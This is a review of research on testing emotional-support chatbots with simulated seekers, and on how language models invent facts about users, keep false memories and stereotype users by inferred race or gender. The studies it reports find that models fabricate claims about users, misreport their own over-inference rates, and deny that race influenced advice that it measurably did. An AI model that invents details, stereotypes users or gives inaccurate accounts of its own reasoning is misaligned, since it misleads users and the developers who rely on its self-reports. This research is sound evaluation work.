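| Appropriate for this user | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Adapts its strategy | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Improves the user's mood | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Empathy | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Information about the user clearly helps, but at a correlation of 0.44, the evaluator's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in how appropriate participants found the replies. That is too little to judge whether a chatbot suited a particular person. An average over 100 profiles is more dependable because random errors tend to cancel out, though a consistent bias would remain.

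The scores may be biased because Qwen3-235B, which does the evaluating, was also one of the 20 chatbots tested. It had the highest average on the Chinese profiles, 4.13 against 4.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues suggest that its training in Chinese helped, but it may also have given higher scores to replies in its own style, as GPT-4 seems to have done in ESC-Eval.

Their main conclusion is that language models are good at general empathy but consistently fail to tailor their support to the user. The scores support this for only some models.

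| Model | Profiles | Empathy | Appropriate for this user | Helps resolve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 3.70 | 2.79 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chinese | 4.45 | 3.61 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5 | Chinese | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | English | 4.66 | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 4.67 | 4.63 | 3.82 |

GPT-4o fits the description, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher for appropriateness than for empathy, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same for both. Their weak points were improving the user's mood, helping with the problem and avoiding repetition. Both models date from late 2025, so the failure to tailor support seems more a limit of older and smaller models than a lasting one.

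A low score for fit is also hard to interpret, because the chatbots in EmoHarbor don't get the profile. They have to ask questions to learn what the user is like, and Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models rarely ask questions. A chatbot might do much better if it had a card. The score also depends partly on whether the chatbot triggers the right lines in a script that a model helped to write.

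### The seeker who is too easy to help

The main objection to all these tests is that simulated seekers cooperate too much. They explain their problem clearly, answer every question, accept advice and soon feel better. Language models are trained to be helpful and agreeable, and they seem to stay that way even when playing someone who isn't.

In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) scored the emotional tone of simulated seekers using VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). ESC-Judge's seekers averaged 0.92 and ESC-Role's 0.89, while seekers from the simulator Heo and colleagues built averaged −0.06. They don't give a figure for real seekers, so the right value is unknown, but people asking for emotional support are unlikely to average near 0.9.

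They collected 11,066 support conversations from Reddit, without removing rude or clumsy messages, and trained the simulator on 8,868 of them. Each of its profiles uses nine features to describe how the person behaves in the conversation, and a short summary to describe the problem. There are no fields for age, gender or occupation. The model that writes the summary is told to mention age or gender only if the post does, and never to guess. The example below is for someone who has failed to get into medical school.

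| Feature | Entry |
|---|---|
| Way of coping | Works through emotions |
| Resistance to help | High |
| Engagement | High |
| Self-disclosure | 2 out of 4 |
| Reactions to the supporter | All negative |
| Style | Upset |
| Length of messages | Medium |
| Swearing | Yes |
| Length of conversation | Long |

The nine features come partly from labels that a model assigned to the conversations. On a sample of 60, its labels matched people's 84% of the time, but the people agreed with one another only 57% of the time on average, so a label such as "high resistance" is a rough description.

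To build the simulator, Heo and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict a Reddit seeker's next message from the profile and the conversation so far. They then froze this model and added four small sets of adjustable weights, called experts, to each layer. The layer's output becomes

*y* = *Wx* + *α*₁Δ₁(*x*) + *α*₂Δ₂(*x*) + *α*₃Δ₃(*x*) + *α*₄Δ₄(*x*)

Here *Wx* is the frozen layer's output, and each Δ is one expert's correction. The four *α* values add up to 1 and set how much each expert counts. A small separate network calculates them from the profile once, at the start, so a withdrawn seeker doesn't become talkative as the conversation gets longer. After training, one expert dealt mainly with open, cooperative seekers and another with withdrawn ones, although nobody had assigned these roles.

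Heo and colleagues then tested whether simulated seekers behaved as their profiles specified. They labelled the finished conversations the same way as the Reddit ones and compared the labels with the profiles using macro F1, where 1 is a perfect match. Macro F1 weights rare and common labels equally, so a simulator can't score well by making every seeker cooperative.

| Simulator | All features | Engagement | Resistance | Self-disclosure |
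|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on Reddit | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Full simulator with experts | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 was explicitly instructed to play some seekers as disengaged, but all its seekers received the same engagement label, which is strong evidence for the objection. Most of the improvement came from training on Reddit, and the experts added a little more. Even the full simulator reached only 0.43 for resistance, so a developer who asks for a resistant seeker often won't get one.

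### How the chatbots' scores fell

Heo and colleagues tested seven chatbots with their own simulator and four others. The last five chatbots in the table are versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different support dataset. GPT-4o-mini rated every conversation from 1 to 5. Each entry gives the score with ESC-Judge's seekers first, then with the Reddit-trained seekers.

| Chatbot | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall |
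|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.98 → 4.48 | 4.07 → 2.82 | 5.00 → 4.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.91 → 4.30 | 4.00 → 3.30 | 5.00 → 4.84 |
| Llama-ExTES | 4.87 → 4.11 | 3.80 → 3.21 | 5.00 → 4.81 |
| Llama-Psych8k | 4.69 → 3.80 | 4.03 → 3.57 | 5.00 → 4.71 |
| Llama-CounselChat | 4.45 → 3.58 | 3.99 → 3.53 | 4.90 → 4.22 |
| Llama-PsyInsight | 4.32 → 3.02 | 3.05 → 1.98 | 4.92 → 4.07 |
| Llama-ESConv | 4.27 → 3.15 | 3.20 → 2.30 | 4.83 → 3.89 |

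Four of the seven chatbots had nearly perfect overall scores with ESC-Judge's seekers, so it was unclear which of them was best. Their scores were further apart with the Reddit-trained seekers. The ranking for suggestions also changed, with GPT-5-mini falling from first place to fifth. In the overall ranking, only Llama-CounselChat and Llama-PsyInsight swapped places.

Making fewer suggestions may not be a fault, since a supporter who holds back advice when a seeker gives one-word answers is following Liu and colleagues' rule of exploring first. But Heo and colleagues also found weaknesses when they read the low-scoring conversations. Chatbots apologised repeatedly when a seeker resisted, and kept asking similar questions when a seeker barely answered.

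An automatic judge might also mark a chatbot down just because the seeker is unpleasant. To test this, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 conversations. Their scores fell more than those of the automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, for both suggestions (1.58 points against 1.07) and comforting (0.90 against 0.83), so it probably wasn't exaggerating the fall. However, the simulators used different sets of troubles, so some of the fall may come from harder problems rather than the seekers' behaviour.

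Reddit users aren't the right model for every service. Heo and colleagues labelled transcripts of spoken counselling in the same way and found that clients talked at greater length than Reddit users but revealed less. They suggest that developers match the profiles to the people they expect to serve.

### Learning from counsellors' hardest clients

In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight counsellors with doctoral-level training in psychology drew on their own practice to play difficult seekers with Chinese support chatbots, then discussed what had gone wrong. They described six ways a seeker can be difficult: signs of serious risk, low engagement, resistance, holding back information, unstable emotions, and rigid or extremely negative thinking.

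The counsellors complained that the chatbots offered a little empathy and then rushed into advice. Some chatbots sided with the seeker so strongly that they could have reinforced a one-sided view. Most seriously, the chatbots often mistook indirect signs of danger for ordinary sadness or a casual goodbye.

The resulting simulator gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a persona card and settings for engagement, resistance, self-disclosure and style. A separate step updates the seeker's emotion after each reply, with a 30% chance of forcing it to worsen. Yang and colleagues chose 50 challenging cases and ran each one twice with each of 17 chatbots, once with these controls and once with only the card and the situation. Another model, Qwen3-Max, scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on EmoHarbor's ten qualities and four new ones.

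Each entry in the table gives the number for the ordinary seeker, calculated from the published percentage drops, followed by the number for the difficult one.

| Chatbot | Empathy | Adapts its strategy | Improves mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 4.9 → 1.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 5.0 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 4.9 → 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 → 2.1 | 3.5 → 1.5 | 3.4 → 1.1 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 4.4 → 2.0 | 3.8 → 1.2 | 3.2 → 1.0 |

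Strong models scored nearly perfectly with the ordinary seeker, even though the cases were the same. So a card that describes a serious problem is not enough to make a seeker hard to help.

The sharp drop in mood improvement is weaker evidence of poor support than it looks, because the simulator has a 30% chance of forcing a decline at each turn. At that rate, 97% of seekers will have had at least one forced decline by the tenth turn, however good the support is. The low engagement scores have the same problem, because the simulator instructs seekers not to engage. The test can still show which chatbots perform better under the same conditions, and the differences between them are large.

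In one conversation, for example, GPT-5.4 began with an open question. The seeker rejected it and asked for practical help, and GPT-5.4 acknowledged the mismatch and gave specific guidance. When the seeker objected that the suggested wording would never persuade their mother, GPT-5.4 changed the aim from persuading her to setting boundaries. In another conversation, EmoLLM kept recommending communication, patience and relaxation after the seeker had called such advice impractical.

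Difficult seekers may also be useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 simulated conversations in which GPT-5.4 supported difficult seekers. The Qwen model's score for adapting its strategy rose from 1.28 to 2.50, compared with 2.14 after training on ordinary seekers. The same simulator was used for the training conversations and the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of difficult seeker.

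The simulator leaves out the counsellors' first category, signs of serious risk, because the safety controls on language models interfere with simulating them. A chatbot could therefore rank first on the test and still miss a veiled mention of suicide. Because of this omission, Yang and colleagues warn against treating the test as a measure of how chatbots handle a crisis.

### Which rankings hold up?

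A chatbot's score depends heavily on who built the test. EmoHarbor and the study by Yang and colleagues both used Chinese profiles, Qwen models as judges and the same ten qualities. In EmoHarbor, SoulChat2.0 had the lowest average of all 20 models and scored 1.11 for adapting its strategy. With Yang and colleagues' ordinary seeker, it was the best of the specialised support chatbots and scored about 3.8 on the same quality. The teams may have used different versions of SoulChat2.0, but their simulated seekers also differed: EmoHarbor's seekers had private thoughts and scripted reactions, while the ordinary seeker had only a card and a situation.

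The tests also give conflicting results on whether specialised training helps. EmoLLM easily beat GPT-4 on ESC-Eval's Chinese cards, where human raters penalised machine-like replies. In the study of difficult seekers, EmoLLM did worse than most general-purpose models. Those models were mostly newer, and a language model did the rating, so the difference could come from better chatbots, a different rater or both.

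Rankings are more believable when they stay the same across different simulators. GPT-5-mini scored highest for comforting with all five simulators that Heo and colleagues tried, including their own, which is a reasonable basis for choosing it over the other six for comforting. It also ranked first for suggestions, but not when the seekers were less cooperative, so a developer shouldn't rely on that result.

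None of the tests measured whether people in distress felt better afterwards. In ESC-Eval's check, people acted out other people's troubles, and in the hard-to-help study, counsellors played clients. EmoHarbor's participants discussed their own problems, but Ye and colleagues selected people in a stable psychological condition. The researchers had these participants' profiles and ratings of five chatbots, but didn't report simulating the same people to see whether the simulated versions would prefer the same chatbots.

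## How often do models invent facts about a user?

A chatbot that has only a few facts about a user can still write as if it knew the person well. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures how often this happens with a test called MirageBench. The test gives a model three facts about a user and asks it to write something personal, such as a dating profile. A second model then counts the claims about the user that the facts don't support.

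### Three facts and six requests

MirageBench has 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as job, home, diet and hobbies. The model under test gets only three remarks that the user might make in passing, never the profile. Alex Chen, for example, works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

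Sun and colleagues had 12 models do six things for each user: write a dating profile, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, write a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday present, describe the user's home, and say what stresses the user most. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Definition | The user mentioned | The model claimed |
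|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Repeats or paraphrases what the user said | An amazing rock climbing trip | The user enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | Watching anime all night, until 4 a.m. | The user might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | Relies on assumptions about a group | Being a software engineer | The user's apartment has a modern, functional design |
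| Fabricated | Has no basis in what the user said | Rock climbing and a cat | The user wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes:

over-inference rate = (stereotype + fabricated) / all claims

A guess counts as over-inference even if it matches the user's full profile, because the model wasn't given that profile when it made the guess.

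### More invention than stereotype

The over-inference rate, the share of claims that were unsupported, ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The mean was 41.6%, with 31.1% of claims fabricated and 10.5% based on stereotypes. A developer who screened a chatbot's output only for stereotypes would therefore miss about three quarters of the unsupported claims.

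The task made more difference than the model.

| Task | Over-inference rate | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| What stresses the user most | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
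| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday present | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

The three facts about the user usually don't cover their home, so a model has to rely on stereotypes about their job or make up the furniture. Letters of recommendation have the most fabricated claims because readers expect them to praise specific achievements, such as mentoring junior colleagues. When suggesting a present, a model can use something the user did mention, for example by choosing a chalk bag for a climber.

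Fifty of the users fit common stereotypes (for example, a female nurse who enjoys yoga), and another 50 go against them (for example, a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting). The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the first group and 37.0% for the second. The models had only the three facts about each user, so the difference must come from those facts. An unexpected combination probably makes a stock description harder to write.

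Of the six questions, the one about stress is closest to emotional support. Rates on that question ranged from 34.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 45.3% for Qwen3-8B. An average answer contained about 11 claims about the user, of which two or three repeated what the user had said and four or five had no support.

Wu and colleagues' model makes the same kind of guess when it picks a problem for a generated card, but the card describes a fictional person. A real seeker who gets an answer based on such a guess may have to correct the chatbot before it can help. Seekers often explain what is wrong early on, though, so a chatbot that lets them talk has less reason to guess.

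### Does the rate apply to support conversations?

Several of the tasks push the rate up. A model has to invent details to describe an apartment it knows nothing about, and Sun and colleagues told every model to be "specific and personalized". The judge also classed "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated when the user had just asked for a weekend itinerary. Without the apartment and letter tasks, the overall rate falls to about 34%. The models also had only three facts to work from, whereas the lonely student's card drew on a whole conversation.

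The judging looks sounder. One person, who couldn't see the judge's decisions, classified 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. The person was usually stricter when they disagreed, and if that pattern held across all the claims, the mean rate would rise from about 42% to about 45%. However, other people might classify the claims differently, and the check covered only claims that the judge had already found. The judge also comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate, and Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the judging with another company's model.

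*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in emotional support conversations with simulated seekers. It counted replies with a concrete detail, such as a place, time or event, that came from neither the seeker nor a search tool. Without tools, the share of such replies ranged from 9% for Qwen3-8B to 61% for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Qwen3-8B did well in the support conversations, partly because it offered fewer concrete details, but it had the worst rate in MirageBench. A model's record on one kind of invention is therefore a poor guide to its record on another. Access to tools such as maps, weather and news cut Qwen3-235B's share to 26%, but these tools can't supply a user's age or job. Sui and colleagues also did not count claims about the user's character or background.

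For *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) created 18 virtual seekers, each based on several ESConv conversations, and extended their stories over many more sessions. Models without a record of the earlier sessions tended to make up experiences for the seeker.

### Asking for a list instead of a portrait

Sun and colleagues also gave the models the same three facts and asked them to list every claim they could "reasonably infer", marking each as directly stated or inferred, with a brief explanation. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, depending on the model.

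The contrast with 41.6% is probably smaller than it looks, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues don't define "incorrect" for the list. In the main test, the judge gave each claim a separate accuracy rating based on the user's full profile, with "incorrect" as one option. If the word means the same for the list, a baseless claim that the profile neither confirms nor contradicts doesn't count as an error.

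Even so, the result suggests that it is safer to request a persona card as separate claims, each with the seeker's words beside it, and to let the model leave fields blank. A developer who asks for a vivid description will get one whether or not the conversation supports it. Wu and colleagues' prompt instead invited speculation. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) includes a stricter prompt, which asks for a summary of the seeker "without making subjective assumptions". But the output is a single paragraph, so a reader has to check it against the conversation to see whether the model complied.

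Asking a model to explain its reasoning doesn't prevent errors either. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B list lasting facts about chatbot users, giving its reasoning and a confidence score for each, and dropped entries that scored below 0.4. Three people then checked 1,983 entries about 77 users, 47 of them real and 30 from synthetic datasets. They judged an additional 22% of entries problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic, though their agreement was modest (kappa 0.31).

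More than half of the entries the annotators were unsure about were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" for someone who had asked for one translation. In another 16%, the model had recorded the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as the marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. MirageBench's own example of a reasonable inference may also be an overgeneralisation, because it describes someone as a night owl on the basis of one late night.

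Models seem to invent less when they are only saving notes about a user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users. GPT-4o rated 77% as restating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One weakly supported memory, "User likes Nirvana", was saved after someone asked for similar bands.

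The 9% in the last two groups is far below MirageBench's 42%, but it could be too low because GPT-4o could treat a user's earlier memories as evidence, so one invented memory might have supported another. It could also be too high, since GPT-4o couldn't see users' uploaded files and some memories that seemed unsupported may have come from them.

### From three facts to 125 inferences

An invented detail can do more harm if a chatbot saves it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model keep a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from three initial facts to an average of 125 inferred attributes, and GLM-5.1's grew to 121.5. The user had made only 11 remarks by then, so both models had inferred about 11 attributes per remark. GPT-5.4 nano's profiles stayed at about 15 attributes, but around 82% of the entries disappeared from one round to the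 next. Some of those entries may have been reworded rather than dropped.

Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded in the second round that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and kept this entry after the user described in the seventh round visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

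The pilot used only two fictional users. Its prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which may explain much of the growth but not the lack of corrections, since models were allowed to remove contradicted entries. The city trip may not be a direct contradiction, though, because someone can know big cities from work. Sun and colleagues also counted inferred attributes without reporting how many were reasonable, so some of the 125 may have been.

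Larger tests of memory systems also find that many errors begin when a system saves information. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing systems tend to produce and accumulate false memories while extracting and updating facts, and that these errors carry over into later answers. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike of them, but the system records that the user dislikes parrots.

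*MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a system answered a question without enough evidence in the earlier conversations. It traced 97.7% of these errors to when the system wrote to memory. A persona card is also easiest to correct when it is written, before any reply depends on it.

### Can a model report its own guessing?

Sun and colleagues tested one possible solution by having each model mark its own unsupported claims after every task, using the same four classes. The table compares the over-inference rates that seven of the models reported for themselves with the judge's figures.

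| Model | Rate by its own report | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-8B reported the least guessing of the 12 models but guessed the most according to the judge, so a developer who relied on self-reports to avoid guessing would choose the wrong model. Across all 12, models with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher rates according to the judge (rank correlation −0.60). With so few models, the plausible range for that correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The pattern also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the correlation is about −0.33, which could easily be chance.

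Self-reports don't seem to help a developer choose between models, though it is less safe to conclude that they favour the wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reported almost the same rate, but the judge's rates for them were ten points apart. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models are stricter than others about what counts as a reasonable inference. The models also divided their answers into claims differently. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims in an average answer, while the judge found 12.

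Self-reports are more useful for comparing one model's answers with one another. In pairs of its own answers, one with more over-inference than usual and one with less, Qwen3.6 Plus reported a higher rate for the worse answer about 83% of the time. Eight of the 12 models did so at least 75% of the time, but Qwen3-8B did so 58% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance. With most of these models, a developer could use the self-reports to decide which cards a person should check first.

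A separate checker can catch more. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions as their human annotators, and it flagged 48% of the entries that people had judged problematic. Adding a description of the common mistakes raised this to 97%, but more than half of the flags were false alarms. A small classifier trained on the human judgements caught 93% with fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues then sent the flagged entries back to the original model for revision. In a trial of 250 entries, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. The model could also remove entries, which raises this share too, so the result doesn't show how many useful details survived.

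### Labelling each entry

Sun and colleagues propose labelling every stored detail as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. A chatbot would then treat any inference without a link as a hypothesis. They didn't test this. For the night-shift worker who sees the children only at breakfast, a labelled card might look like this:

| Entry | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
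| Works nights | Stated | "put me on nights again" |
| Has children | Stated | "my kids" |
| Someone else sets the hours | Inferred | "They've put me" |
| Nurse | Unsupported | None |

A chatbot could use the first three entries straight away. The last should stay off the card unless the worker mentions a job in health care.

Some systems already record the evidence for what they infer about a person. *MatrAIx* (2026), a project that extracts personas from text, lets the model leave a field blank, keeps quotations as evidence, and distinguishes direct evidence, inferences and unsupported fields. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes observed information about a user from a system's inferences, and describes a tool that shows users the messages behind each inference.

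When a memory system shortens its notes, it can lose the labels that record a claim's source and certainty. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with this information in labelled fields and the other with it in brackets. Two models then compressed the notes to a tight word limit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the compression, a separate run of the same model that hadn't seen the original notes could recover the claim's status from 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then registered a prediction, repeated the Haiku test with 60 new claims, and found almost the same difference.

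Separate fields work better than remarks in brackets, but Haiku still lost the label, or the whole claim, more than two thirds of the time. Kwon wrote all the claims and tested models from only one company. Labelled fields also did badly on several claims whose sources conflicted, because each note had only one field for the source. A persona card could have the same problem if a seeker describes a marriage differently from one week to the next.

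Ha and colleagues tested another kind of label, which marks a memory as a lasting fact, a single event or a piece of guidance. Storing the three types separately improved a system's resistance to false memories by up to 28% over earlier methods. Such a label could keep a system from concluding that a user is learning French because they asked for a French translation.

Even when a label is kept, a chatbot may ignore it. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that an "unverified" tag was unreliable and that tentative wording in the entry itself worked better. So if a seeker's messages suggest a hospital job without confirming it, "may work in a hospital" is a safer entry than "Hospital worker (unverified)".

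## When do models fill the gaps with stereotypes?

About a quarter of the unsupported claims in MirageBench came from stereotypes. These claims are harder to catch than other inventions because they sound plausible and are sometimes true. A model can infer from a remark about a hobby or a meal that the seeker belongs to some group, and adjust its replies to match. Researchers call this implicit personalisation because nobody asked the model to do it. When a card gives the seeker's group, a model can also write or play a person with few traits beyond the stereotype of that group.

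### Guessing a race from a favourite soup

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied how models guess a user's group from what the user likes. They built the user's side of 14,000 conversations from templates so they could control what users said about themselves separately from what they talked about. Three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) wrote the replies. After an introduction, each user made six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or friends who joked about the user's character.

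| Introduction | Topics | What the conversation tests |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | Neutral, such as bread | What the model assumes by default |
| No personal details | Typical of a group, such as miso soup | Whether the model guesses the group |
| States a group | Neutral | Whether the model remembers the group |
| States a group | Typical of a different group | Whether the stereotype overrides the statement |

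A model may encode a guess about a user that its answers don't reveal. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore used a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. They trained it only on introductions, some with a personal detail, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and some without. The training data contained no stereotypes, so if the probe classifies a user as Asian after a conversation about miso soup, the model is representing that user much as it represents someone who has said they are Asian.

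After conversations full of stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when users asked directly about their own race, age, gender or social class, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so a developer who tested for stereotyping this way would have found almost nothing. The guesses did affect replies to other requests. When one user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture" after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

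Stating an identity reduced stereotyping but did not always prevent it. With Llama, the probe's accuracy on stated details stayed above 90% when the topics were neutral. When the topics were stereotypically associated with another group, the probe's result for the user's gender was wrong in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma did worse. For users who said they were white or non-binary, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe's result matched the stereotyped group more often than the stated one.

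Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by changing their internal numbers. The probe has a set of weights for each group, and adding the weights for "male", for example, to these numbers pushes the model towards treating the user as a man. This worked well for users who had stated their group. By the end of the conversation, the models rated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. But when the push was too strong, the models answered with only the group's name.

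The correction failed for users who had not stated their demographic group. Pushing the models towards "no information" made them mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. Such users are more common in emotional support, where people may never mention their race or age.

Real seekers probably give weaker cues than these users, who brought up six stereotyped items in a row. But the same kind of mistake also occurs in real conversations. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, the model took fluent English as a sign that a user was American and technical skill as a sign that a user was Western. It misidentified roughly a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British. A support chatbot that made this mistake could give someone in Lahore the number of an American crisis line.

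### Does a model act on its guess?

A probe can show that a model contains information about the user, but not that the model uses it. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether models use it by asking five of them for film recommendations. Each request followed one of two conversations on the same subjects, one with cues such as slang or a holiday and one without. There were 50 pairs of conversations for each of nine groups.

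Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users changed no model's recommendations. Yan and colleagues also measured how much each cue changed the model's internal numbers. Larger internal changes tended to go with larger changes in the recommendations, most clearly for the cues associated with Black users and with children, where the correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.85.

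They then removed the internal movement while three of the models were writing. This often reduced stereotyping more than telling the models to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased it. The result is good evidence that the guess causes some of the change. But removing one cue's effect without disturbing another's worked only for some models and groups, so the method is not yet a dependable fix.

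*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that listen to speech could usually tell a speaker's gender from the voice, but made little use of it when choosing an answer. When the researchers stated the gender explicitly, the models adapted their answers much more. A persona card has the same effect, because it makes explicit a detail the model might otherwise have ignored.

### Advice that follows race

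Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked chatbots for advice with higher stakes than film recommendations, such as where to study and where to live. They generated about 120,000 requests from imaginary Americans who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some users stated their race, some mentioned something associated with it, such as an organisation they had volunteered for, and some wrote in a dialect. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate what share of people in each recommended place belonged to the user's race.

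Stating a race had the largest effect. Mentioning an organisation or interest associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The models also gave different reasons for their advice. When requests differed only in dialect, the models emphasised lenient admissions more for Hispanic students and part-time work opportunities more for Black students.

The researchers also had users ask whether their race had influenced the recommendations. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

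| Model | Model said race mattered | Model said it didn't | User gave no sign of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2% | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

If the denials were true, the last two columns would match. They differ by only a few percentage points, but in the same direction for every model. When users had given only indirect cues, the models acknowledged at most 7.7% of the time that race had played a part.

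Kantharuban and colleagues don't think models should always ignore race. Someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants it to count, while someone who reveals their race indirectly by mentioning volunteering may not. If both users' persona cards have the same entry under "race", the model can't distinguish the user who offered the detail as relevant from the one who revealed it in passing.

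Leaving race out doesn't make the advice neutral, though. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they stated their race, which suggests that the default answers already suited them. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable advice.

How these guesses affect people over time is less clear. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, instructed its model not to speculate about participants, and lists the effects of inferred traits as an important research gap.

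### How to measure a caricature

A model playing a person from a card may produce a caricature, a character who exaggerates the traits associated with a group and has few others. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a way to measure this. In one of its examples, GPT-4 wrote comments for a forum on computers and electronics. It wrote about computers when playing "a person", but mostly about identity when playing "a nonbinary person".

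Their method sets defaults for comparison, then measures individuation and, finally, exaggeration. The defaults are "a person" writing about the topic and the character writing about no particular topic. To measure individuation, or whether the character differs from the default person at all, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 comments as the character and 100 as "a person", then trained a program to tell them apart. An accuracy of 50% would mean the two sets were indistinguishable. Being distinguishable isn't a fault in itself, since groups do differ in their opinions.

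Exaggeration asks whether the character talks about the group when they should be talking about the topic. The researchers collected words typical of the character when given no topic, and words typical of the topic when given no character. They used these to draw a line from "all topic" to "all group" and measured where each comment fell:

exaggeration = (*s*(character on topic) − *s*(person on topic)) / (*s*(character, no topic) − *s*(person on topic))

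Here *s* is a text's average position on the line. Suppose a default person's comments about computers score −0.2, the nonbinary character's comments on no particular topic score 0.4, and that character's comments about computers score 0.25. The result is 0.45 / 0.6, or 0.75. The character's comments about computers are three quarters of the way from talking about computers to talking about being nonbinary.

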